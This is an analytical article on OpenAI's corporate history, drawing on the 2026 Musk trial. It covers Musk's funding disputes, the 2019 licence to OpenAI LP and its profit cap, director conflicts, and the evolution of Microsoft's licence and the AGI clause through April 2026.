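Musk had stopped a gift before he received the letter. In an August email, Birchall told Musk that he had "held off" on the usual quarterly $5 million and asked whether to keep holding it. Musk said yes. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had used his funding promises to bully the others (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brockman testified that Musk cut off the money to pressure them. Piedmont Exedra's report of that testimony dates the cut to 2018, but the August email is better evidence of when it began.

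Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the jury he lost confidence in the others, and that the "final straw" came when they went back on terms they had agreed to. His account explains his message of 20 September better than the gift he withheld in August, before the others had turned down his September terms. Like any donor, Musk was free to stop giving, but he was also a director of the charity, and he was withholding money from it while he bargained for his own stake in a company.

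OpenAI depended heavily on Musk's money. He gave about $38 million up to May 2017, far less than the $1 billion mentioned at the launch, but according to Brockman's journal, Musk complained in November that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. He kept paying rent for OpenAI's offices until 2020.

In early October Zilis passed on Musk's conditions for treating the others as committed to the nonprofit. Brockman testified that they had to stay for two years, agree not to recruit OpenAI's staff after leaving, and let Musk appoint two more directors to the nonprofit's board. If the board still had only the three directors in the August filing, Musk would then have held three of five votes, including his own, which is a majority. If Brockman and Karnofsky had already joined, he would have held three of seven and needed one ally.

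This request deserves as much attention as the September terms because the nonprofit already owned the technology. A majority on its board would have let Musk decide how the technology was used without creating a new company or paying for the assets. The others never accepted, and the quarterly gifts did not resume.

Musk was less strict about recruiting by his own companies. In June 2017 he hired Karpathy from OpenAI for Tesla, writing that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". In October, the same month he set his no-recruiting condition, he told a Neuralink co-founder that he had no problem with pitching jobs to people at OpenAI. He told the jury that people should have the right to work where they want.

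### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, which he said would give it an immediate budget of a billion dollars. Zilis testified that a Tesla board seat for Altman was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). In the January 2018 email that Musk endorsed, Karpathy suggested that Tesla could serve as OpenAI's "cash cow", with self-driving cars paying for AI research.

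Tesla had already benefited from the lab. OpenAI says that in early 2017 Musk asked it to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Sutskever, Brockman and two colleagues spent significant time on it, according to OpenAI, which doesn't mention any payment.

A merger with Tesla would have put OpenAI's technology under a company that had to maximise returns for its shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected in "Honest Thoughts" to buying the chip company Cerebras through Tesla for that reason, and the objection applied more strongly to OpenAI itself. Musk ran Tesla and was also a director of the nonprofit, so the other directors would have had to show that the nonprofit got a fair price. The proposal never reached that stage, because OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman wrote in November that he and Sutskever would have preferred a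 public benefit corporation, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

The founders also considered selling a cryptocurrency to raise $10 billion. OpenAI says Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018, but on 31 January he rejected it as a threat to the lab's credibility. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only solutions he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. He said OpenAI would need much larger donations and "highly credible people" on its board, which he called very weak.

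Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. He told them to pursue the path they saw to billions of dollars a year and said that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. In a 25 March email released in the lawsuit, Zilis told him that he was still technically a director and suggested that he resign, effective 20 February.

Zilis testified that she asked Musk whether to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or to start distancing herself from OpenAI, and he chose the first. She joined OpenAI's board in 2020 but said that as a director she did not discuss her work there with him.

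### Brockman's journal and the two accounts

OpenAI says it refused to let one person control AGI. Musk says he funded a charity and tried to stop his co-founders from turning it into a business for themselves. He testified that he does not object to for-profit AI companies, only to converting a nonprofit into one. The jury did not have to choose between these accounts because it found that he had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

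Brockman's journal is Musk's best evidence. In August 2017 Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters reports that when Musk's lawyer put this line to Brockman at the trial, Brockman acknowledged that his stake in OpenAI was now worth close to $30 billion. On 6 November Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and formed a company three months later, "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that the judge cited this passage when she let Musk's fraud claim go to trial.

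The text around the "lie" passage helps OpenAI's case. Brockman was working out what he could honestly tell Musk, and he decided against promising commitment. He and Sutskever also considered removing Musk from the board, but Sutskever felt that this would be morally wrong. The context is less helpful to OpenAI on another line, in which Brockman predicted that Musk would accuse them, "correctly", of hiding that they still wanted a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew of this preference. In September, however, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and would need to give him a guarantee, which they never gave.

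The evidence favours OpenAI on the terms Musk sought. He asked for a majority of the shares and the board, and then for seats that might have given him a majority on the nonprofit's board as well. The Tesla proposal is especially hard to reconcile with protecting a charity, because it would have moved the lab into his company. Musk has the stronger case on how candid the others were after September. His warning about funding someone else's startup also looks reasonable, given what Brockman was writing in private.

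Musk and OpenAI each chose which documents to publish. Musk's lawyers quoted his September 2017 remark that OpenAI should remain "essentially" philanthropic, but left out the part of the sentence where he asked how to turn the nonprofit into a company. OpenAI's 2024 timeline lists majority equity as Musk's demand. It doesn't include the share table, released in the trial exhibits, in which Brockman and Sutskever offered him that equity.

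## The 2019 licence from the nonprofit to its own company

On 11 March 2019, about a year after Musk left the board, Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for computing, staff and supercomputers. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners put in money and share the returns. The company already employed about 100 people, most of the lab's staff. Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes Altman's later remark that the founders had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit".

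OpenAI LP had staff but no technology of its own, so it needed a licence from the nonprofit. Three of the nonprofit's eight directors worked for OpenAI LP.

### What the nonprofit gave and what it received

The California version of OpenAI's 2020 tax return describes the exchange. The nonprofit contributed an exclusive licence to all the IP it had "developed to date". In return it received a limited partner interest in OpenAI LP "with a value commensurate with the contribution". This interest was separate from its control of the general partner. The nonprofit relied on an independent appraisal, and a majority of its independent directors approved the deal.

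The nonprofit therefore kept title to its early work, as it had told the IRS it would. This partly answers whether OpenAI's IP belonged to the nonprofit or to its for-profit subsidiary, a question the Associated Press raised in a 2024 story carried by TribLive.

According to the return, the partnership needed the licence to carry out research for the nonprofit's mission. That is a good reason to grant a licence but a weak reason to make it exclusive, because the partnership could have done the same research without exclusivity. Exclusivity mattered more to investors, and the nonprofit lost some leverage by granting it, because it could no longer take the technology elsewhere if it disagreed with its own company.

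"Commensurate" means that the two sides of the exchange matched, but it does not indicate how large either was. The balance sheet in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 doesn't show the amount either. It lists zero for both investments and intangible assets, although the nonprofit held a stake in the partnership and title to the early IP. These zeros probably reflect accounting practice, not anyone's estimate of value. The same return does give a value for a much smaller deal, the sale of $208,690 of assets to OpenAI LP at fair market value. Siviq's data for 2018 include $600,000 of intellectual property, but OpenAI received that as a gift.

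### The chain of control

The nonprofit was the only member of OpenAI GP LLC, the general partner that ran OpenAI LP. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on payouts but no power to manage the business. OpenAI GP LLC also managed OpenAI LLC, a company below the partnership. Microsoft later took its stake in OpenAI LLC.

The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the whole group, however small the nonprofit's share of the profits. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) could not determine the exact share but inferred from the tax returns that it was 50% or less.

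Tax law gave OpenAI a strong reason to build the chain this way. A charity that puts its work into a partnership with private investors can lose its exemption if the investors steer the work towards their own profit. Aprill and her co-authors cite the case of St. David's, a Texas charity that had put all its hospital assets into a partnership with a for-profit company. The appeals court wrote that if a nonprofit keeps control of such a partnership, courts presume that the partnership's activities mainly serve the charitable purpose.

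OpenAI took other precautions. The partnership agreement ranked the charitable purpose above investors' profits, and the partnership's contracts with the nonprofit had to be on arm's-length terms or terms better for the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed paperwork that opened with a large purple box warning them that the partnership might never make a profit and that the general partner could reinvest all the cash. But the nonprofit reported no written policy for evaluating joint ventures in either its 2020 return or the 2021 return published by ProPublica. In 2016, it had told the IRS that it did not plan any joint ventures with for-profit companies.

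### How the cap worked

OpenAI LP capped the total each investor could receive. It negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance and set it at 100 times the investment for the first round, so a $1 million investment could return at most $100 million (Fortune, 2024). Lower multiples were expected in later rounds. Everything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The table shows how the cap would divide the payouts on that stake.

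| Payouts on the stake without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The nonprofit would receive money from this stake only after the investor had been paid 100 times the original investment, when all further payments would go to the nonprofit. Even if the stake paid out 50 times the investment, the investor would keep all $500 million, and the nonprofit would earn only what its own limited partner interest paid. The partnership did not have to pay out its profits, so the investor might never reach the cap even if the partnership became very valuable.

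OpenAI described the 100-fold multiple as "commensurate with the risks". Ignoring the years of waiting, an investor with a 1% chance of reaching the cap and a 99% chance of losing everything would break even on average. Those odds do not seem unreasonable for a lab with no product. But OpenAI also said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. If the founders believed this, the nonprofit's claim on the excess could have been worth far more than anything it had licensed.

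Musk testified in 2026 that the 2019 and 2021 investments had not troubled him because the cap limited their returns, Local News Matters reports. The cap lasted until the recapitalisation of October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit's stake became conventional equity.

### Who counted as disinterested

OpenAI's announcement promised that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. According to the California version of the 2020 return, the nonprofit's officers and a minority of its directors held direct or indirect interests in the partnership, and a committee of disinterested directors made "all major decisions" about it.

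The announcement also listed the board members, so readers can work out who could have served on that committee. The list includes Zilis, which means she had joined the board by March 2019, not in 2020 as some accounts say.

| Director in March 2019 | Role | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI LP | Employee and officer |
| Brockman | Chairman and chief technology officer | Employee and officer |
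| Sutskever | Chief scientist | Employee and officer |
| Reid Hoffman | Outside director | Hoffman's charitable foundation invested in OpenAI LP |
| Karnofsky | Outside director | Family ties to Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher |
| Zilis | Outside director | The nonprofit paid her $200,000 in 2020 |
| D'Angelo | Outside director | None reported |
| McCauley | Outside director | None reported |

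The committee's members probably came from the five outside directors, and D'Angelo and McCauley are the clearest candidates. Hoffman is harder to judge because he would not have profited personally from a charitable foundation's investment but might still have wanted it to do well. Karnofsky's conflict depends on whether Amodei held equity in the partnership, which offered equity to employees. If this board approved the licence, three votes would have been a majority of the outside directors, whether or not Hoffman is counted.

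The tax returns count independent directors differently. OpenAI's 2019 return lists eight directors, six of them independent, although only five of the eight directors in March had no job at the partnership. The board may have changed by December, or one of the employees may have met the IRS's test for independence, which looks mainly at pay and business dealings. The 2020 return lists only four of eight directors as independent. These are probably Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo and McCauley, the four who received no reported pay that year. Zilis's pay would explain why she is not among them. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the board "remains majority independent", but the 2020 return counts only half the board as independent.

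Altman was on both sides of the deal, as a director of the nonprofit and chief executive of the partnership. By 2020 he was also the nonprofit's president. Its return for that year lists him as working 10 hours a week for the nonprofit and 30 for related organisations, which paid him $55,108. Because he was an officer, the statement that the nonprofit's officers held direct or indirect interests in the partnership covers him. Any interest he had was probably indirect, because Beaty reported in 2024 that the board was still discussing whether to pay him in equity. Brockman's interest is much clearer, since he had a stake that later became worth close to $30 billion.

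The announced rule had a gap because it applied to directors with financial stakes in the partnership but not to those employed by it. Altman, a chief executive with no equity, could in theory have voted on a deal between the nonprofit and the company he ran. The committee closed this gap if it treated employment as a conflict of interest, which it probably would be under Delaware's current law.

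The committee was a better safeguard than OpenAI's three-person board could have offered in 2017, but it had weaknesses. The officers who ran the partnership were best placed to decide which decisions were "major". All the directors, including those with stakes, could vote on who joined the board. The committee also depended on the officers for information. McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure, but that it needed the lab's leaders to keep the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reports.

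The committee's records are another concern. In the 2020 return, the nonprofit answered yes when asked whether its board documented its meetings promptly, but no when asked the same about committees with authority to act for the board. The committee may have kept no timely minutes, or it may have only made recommendations that the full board then adopted. The answer covers 2020, so it may not describe how the directors handled the 2019 licence, but the same committee was supposed to make all major decisions about the partnership.

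### What a buyer would have paid in 2019

Fair market value depends on what informed parties knew at the time. Appraisers usually estimate it from the cost of replacing an asset, the price of similar assets, or the income the asset should produce. Each method is hard to apply to OpenAI's early IP.

Replacement cost gives the most definite figure. The nonprofit had received about $97 million in contributions by the end of 2018, not all of which went to research. A competitor could probably have rebuilt the technology for less, because OpenAI had published most of its research and a competitor would not have had to repeat its failed experiments. By this method, the existing work was worth tens of millions of dollars, and probably not more than $100 million.

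Few sales are comparable. Even Google's purchase of DeepMind, the obvious comparison, was of a whole lab, including its staff and future work. A licence to code and model weights, without the people who understood them, would have been worth much less.

Income is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI said in March 2019 that it would focus "exclusively" on new technology and not on commercial products, and its first paid service for developers was still in a limited private test in 2020. A buyer would therefore have had to guess the chance of a distant success, and two well-informed buyers could easily have differed by a factor of ten. If the IP had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to $100 billion of profit, its expected value was $100 million before any discount for time or for further spending, and if the chance was 1 in 100, it was $1 billion.

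There were also few buyers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the court in 2026 that his company had taken the risk when nobody else would (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella was defending Microsoft's own deals, so the remark deserves some caution. But Microsoft began investing in 2019, so at least one large company saw considerable value in OpenAI that year. It was paying mainly for what the lab might build next, though, so its investment is weak evidence of the price of the older work.

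The lab's later growth does not prove that the partnership underpaid for the licence. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Much of the difference came from computing power and research that investors funded after the licence. The nonprofit also shared in the growth, and at the 2026 trial Microsoft's lawyer put the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, argued that without outside investment the nonprofit would have owned a larger share of a much less valuable company (TechYes, *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby*, 2026).

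OpenAI's later growth is still some evidence of what the appraiser should have considered. In 2019, OpenAI was telling investors that it might create enormous value. An appraisal based only on the cost of the existing code would have left out a possibility that the lab took seriously.

The trial did not settle the price of the licence. Musk's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that in deals made in 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it received. Microsoft's lawyer challenged his expertise, saying he could not value OpenAI's IP. Schizer answered that he did not need to know about AI to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Coates replied that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters. Schizer's criticism applies less to the 2019 deal,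 because OpenAI reported an appraisal for it.

### The staff and the next inventions

Critics can accept the appraisal and still object to the deal, because the nonprofit lost much more than the use of its old IP. The staff who would make the next inventions also moved to the partnership. The nonprofit reported 125 employees for 2019, 11 for 2020 and, according to OpenAI's 2023 return, two for 2023. Its spending on everything except pay and grants, a category that would include computing, fell from $36.1 million in 2018 to $2.6 million in 2019. In 2020 its largest expense by far was a $10 million grant to another charity, UBI Charitable.

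The licence covered only what the nonprofit had already developed. The partnership's own staff would produce any future work, so the licence did not need to cover it. The nonprofit's 2020 return lists GPT-3 among its accomplishments "through its control" of OpenAI LP. If the nonprofit had built GPT-3 itself, it would have owned the model and could have charged the partnership for it.

The sale price of a whole business normally reflects its trained staff and unfinished projects. If the appraiser valued only the licence, the limited partner interest the nonprofit received did not compensate it for either.

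OpenAI's defenders reasonably reply that a charity does not own its researchers, who could have left for Google at any time, and that it could not have paid for the computing that GPT-3 needed. OpenAI's trial lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that the mission would not have been feasible without for-profit partnerships and structures. It is also not unusual for a charity to own a company. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own.

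This reply justifies creating the partnership better than it justifies the terms. The nonprofit needed investors, but its board could have asked for a royalty on future models, a right to use them, or a lower cap. The threat of staff leaving is also an awkward defence, because the people who would have led them out included directors and officers with interests in the partnership.

In return for its future work, the nonprofit received control of the partnership and the profits above the cap. Control may have been the more valuable of the two. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who has advised AI companies, said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that removing the nonprofit's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. Together, the two could have been fair compensation even for the staff and their later inventions, but only if the nonprofit kept both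 or received full value for giving them up.

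## Microsoft's licence and the board's power to declare AGI

In July 2019, four months after OpenAI announced its new company, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it and received its first rights to OpenAI's technology. Those rights covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's directors were to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Each later contract gave Microsoft more rights. The directors never used their power, which OpenAI agreed to limit in October 2025 and to drop in April 2026.

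### What Microsoft bought between 2019 and 2023

Microsoft had given OpenAI discounted computing since 2016, in exchange for credit as a sponsor. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the lab had left Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for Google's by early 2018. GeekWire reported that Scott and Microsoft's finance chief sent their board a memo in June 2019 asking it to approve the $1 billion investment. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead in AI and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. Microsoft also wanted a customer demanding enough to show it what kind of data centres to build.

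The main terms appear in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling in the same lawsuit. Microsoft paid $1 billion for an interest in OpenAI LP, with a right to profits of up to $20 billion. Under a separate collaboration agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and be the lab's only supplier of cloud computing. In return, Microsoft could commercialise one model exclusively for one year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. The nonprofit also signed this agreement, so its directors had accepted a restriction on open-sourcing at least one model, although the charity's certificate promised to "seek to open source technology".

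The licence was narrow, covering one model for one year, and the directors had a good argument for it. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, testified that access to the technology was central to the company's willingness to invest, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). If no one else would have built the supercomputer, a year of exclusive access may have been the only practical way to get one.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's first supercomputer, and in September 2020 the press reported that Microsoft had licensed the model exclusively. GPT-3 may have been the one model that the 2019 agreement allowed for, in which case Microsoft had already paid for it with its investment and the computer. Musk wrote publicly that the licence seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the next month include the words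 "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to refer to OpenAI.

Microsoft's licence was exclusive in a narrower sense than usual, because OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology. A business could buy access to a model from either company, but no third company could get Microsoft's rights.

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each time, it promised more supercomputing and received wider rights to the technology. By the 2023 investment, it had access through 2030 unless the board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*.

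| Investment | Amount | Most that Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion at first | About 7 |

In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, GeekWire reported. The projection equals the sum of the three caps, so it assumed that Microsoft would reach all of them. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

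The nonprofit was to receive only what remained after investors had reached their caps, so each annual increase in the cap reduced its claim. Four annual increases of 20% would raise the 2023 cap from $60 billion to about $124 billion. An OpenAI witness put the partnership's original cap at more than $250 billion. The 2023 contract therefore reduced the nonprofit's financial claim while widening Microsoft's licence.

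Microsoft and OpenAI also shared revenue. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue from its products, and OpenAI received 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling access to OpenAI's technology on Microsoft's servers.

Microsoft's largest contribution was computing. Michael Wetter, who leads its corporate development, testified that its total spending related to OpenAI, including investments and hosting costs, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. Microsoft recovered much of this as revenue from OpenAI. Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, found $24.1 billion of such revenue in Microsoft's accounts for the year to June 2026. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports $10 billion for a single quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue.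 Both revenue figures combine OpenAI's cloud bills with the revenue share, so they don't show what the licence alone was worth.

### How the AGI clause worked

OpenAI announced in July 2019 that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes that announcement and later versions of the clause. OpenAI later explained that the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had "attained AGI". According to wording quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI would exclude an AGI system "from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

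On this wording, a vote would have left Microsoft with the models it already had. If the board had decided that a successor to GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft could have kept selling products built on GPT-4 but would have had no right to the successor. Willison describes a broader effect, in which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. The difference would have mattered a lot in the first few months. After that, customers would have had little reason to keep paying for GPT-4 if the new system was much better.

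The definition came from OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two directors acting in good faith could easily disagree about whether a system met it. They might measure "most" work by occupations, hours or wages, and they might differ on whether a system that writes excellent software but cannot fix a pipe should qualify. The vagueness gave the board wide discretion, but it also gave Microsoft many points to dispute in court.

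The Information reported in December 2024 that under a later agreement between the companies, made in 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. In documents it gave investors, OpenAI put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the Charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

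The reported wording requires only the ability to make the profits, so the board could have relied on a forecast before anyone had earned them. But a forecast of $100 billion would have been easy to challenge, particularly because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test had required profits already earned, Microsoft's access would probably have expired in 2030, before the board could have ended it.

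The profit test also changed the clause's purpose. The licence had excluded AGI, as the Charter defined it, because AGI was too important for one company to have special rights to it. Under the profit test, Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could afford to pay the early investors in full. That condition protects an investor's return and has little to do with whether a system is safe or who should benefit from it.

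### What the directors knew

Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, had one main safety demand for the 2019 Microsoft deal, which was to preserve the Charter's "merge and assist" commitment. Under that commitment, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that was closer to building safe AGI and help it instead. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a *New Yorker* account in which Altman denied that the provision existed and Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

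This account comes from Amodei, who was not a director and later founded a competitor. If it is accurate, Altman, the chief executive, was wrong about an important term of the contract just before it took effect. Directors who relied on his description would have approved a power that undermined one of OpenAI's published safety commitments.

Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI director whose foundation had invested in OpenAI LP, also sat on Microsoft's board. Under the bylaws' article on interested directors, the safest course was for the other directors to approve the 2019 deal without relying on his vote.

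Shivon Zilis voted for the 2023 contract as a director, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. She also testified that Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interests in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and did not vote on a proposed energy contract with it. Zilis still found the deal "super out of left field". Her testimony suggests that the board knew how to keep conflicted directors out of a vote, but that their recusal did not settle whether a deal was sensible.

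The evidence on whether the board was kept informed is worse for OpenAI. Helen Toner, who joined the board in late 2021, testified that the directors did not know in advance about GPT-4's release. She also learned that Microsoft had released a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had set up to review risky models. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reports.

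Toner and McCauley both voted to dismiss Altman, so they had reason to stress his failings, but their testimony bears directly on the AGI clause. To keep AGI from Microsoft, the board had to recognise it before Microsoft received it. Directors who heard about a model after its release could not do that. They also had almost no staff of their own to test a model, since the nonprofit reported two employees for 2023. Nadella testified that he was not aware of any full-time employees there before March 2026.

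The 2023 contract is also one of the two deals that Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, thought the nonprofit had not properly valued. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts. But a board extending an investor's rights and raising the cap on that investor's return had good reason to get an independent valuation.

### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft signed new terms when OpenAI recapitalised in October 2025. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare it too early (Fortune, 2025). Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify OpenAI's declaration. When it announced the terms, Microsoft (2025) did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them.

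The new dates mattered more than the panel. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so even a verified declaration of AGI would no longer end its rights to those models.

Microsoft would keep its rights to research methods only through 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. This category covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, as well as models meant only for research or internal use. It excluded model weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, all of which Microsoft kept its rights to. A verified declaration would therefore have stopped Microsoft from learning how OpenAI builds its newest systems, but Microsoft could still have run the ones OpenAI sold.

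OpenAI's consumer hardware was no longer part of the licence. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, and it could release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they met certain capability criteria. Microsoft described this last permission as new, which suggests that the earlier contracts had restricted such releases. If so, the nonprofit had for some years needed a commercial partner's consent to pursue an aim named in its certificate.

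Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing limits well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

The board lost the final decision on AGI and the ability to cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models and products. It could still start the process, because the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, although the announcement refers to a declaration by "OpenAI" without specifying that the nonprofit's directors would make it. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research methods and the revenue share. These were worth a lot of money, so OpenAI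 still had a reason to declare AGI and Microsoft to resist.

### The April 2026 amendment

These terms lasted six months. In February 2026 the two companies said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April they announced an amendment that made AGI irrelevant to most of the contract.

The immediate cause was Amazon's plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would in turn buy computing on Amazon's chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Selling OpenAI's products through Amazon's cloud could have breached Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft had reportedly considered suing.

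Under the amendment described by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, but they must normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

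| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2030, unless the board declared AGI | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Yes, though OpenAI could sell its own products | Until AGI | None |
| Research methods | Same as for models | Through 2030 or until verified AGI | Transfers being wound down |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of sales | 20% until verified AGI | 20% through 2030, up to a cap |
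| Who determines AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | No effect on the licence or the payments |

Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* relays a report that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales, if earlier payments don't count towards it. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI could have ended the payments much sooner.

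OpenAI has also begun to wind down the transfer of its most advanced research to Microsoft, which will receive only what it needs to commercialise OpenAI's models. OpenAI thus obtained by negotiation one of the main things that a declaration of AGI would have given it. Neither company announced any change to the 2025 agreement's exclusion of consumer hardware, so it probably still applies.

### Could the board ever have used its power?

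Before October 2025, declaring AGI would have set OpenAI's board against the company that supplied its computing. The directors would have refused Microsoft a system that OpenAI could barely offer to anyone without Microsoft's help, because running a new system for millions of customers takes far more computing than an ordinary lab owns. Microsoft would presumably have disputed the declaration in court, and OpenAI would have had to find new investors while the case continued.

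At one point Microsoft had contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company, and Wetter acknowledged that it held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions. Musk's lawyers argued that this amounted to control. Wetter answered that Microsoft had never rejected a request. According to Lopatto (2026), he also testified that all the limited partners had such rights and that Microsoft never had a majority on the board. Musk's lawyers probably overstated the case, since a veto over mergers or financing does not let anyone run a company. But it would have let Microsoft block some of the deals that OpenAI needed to survive without Microsoft.

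Microsoft was also well placed to continue without OpenAI. It could place 20 full-time employees inside the company and held broad rights to the existing technology. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Nadella told a magazine, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He testified that he had been trying to reassure customers, The American Bazaar reports. The board reversed the dismissal within five days, after Microsoft offered to hire the staff. A declaration of AGI would have harmed Microsoft far more than Altman's dismissal, so the directors could have expected at least as much resistance.

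Getting enough votes to declare AGI was less of an obstacle. In the autumn of 2023 the board had three members who worked for the company (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outside directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). OpenAI's 2019 rule on directors with financial stakes would have excluded at least Brockman from the vote. The outside directors could then have won three to two even if Altman and Sutskever had both voted no.

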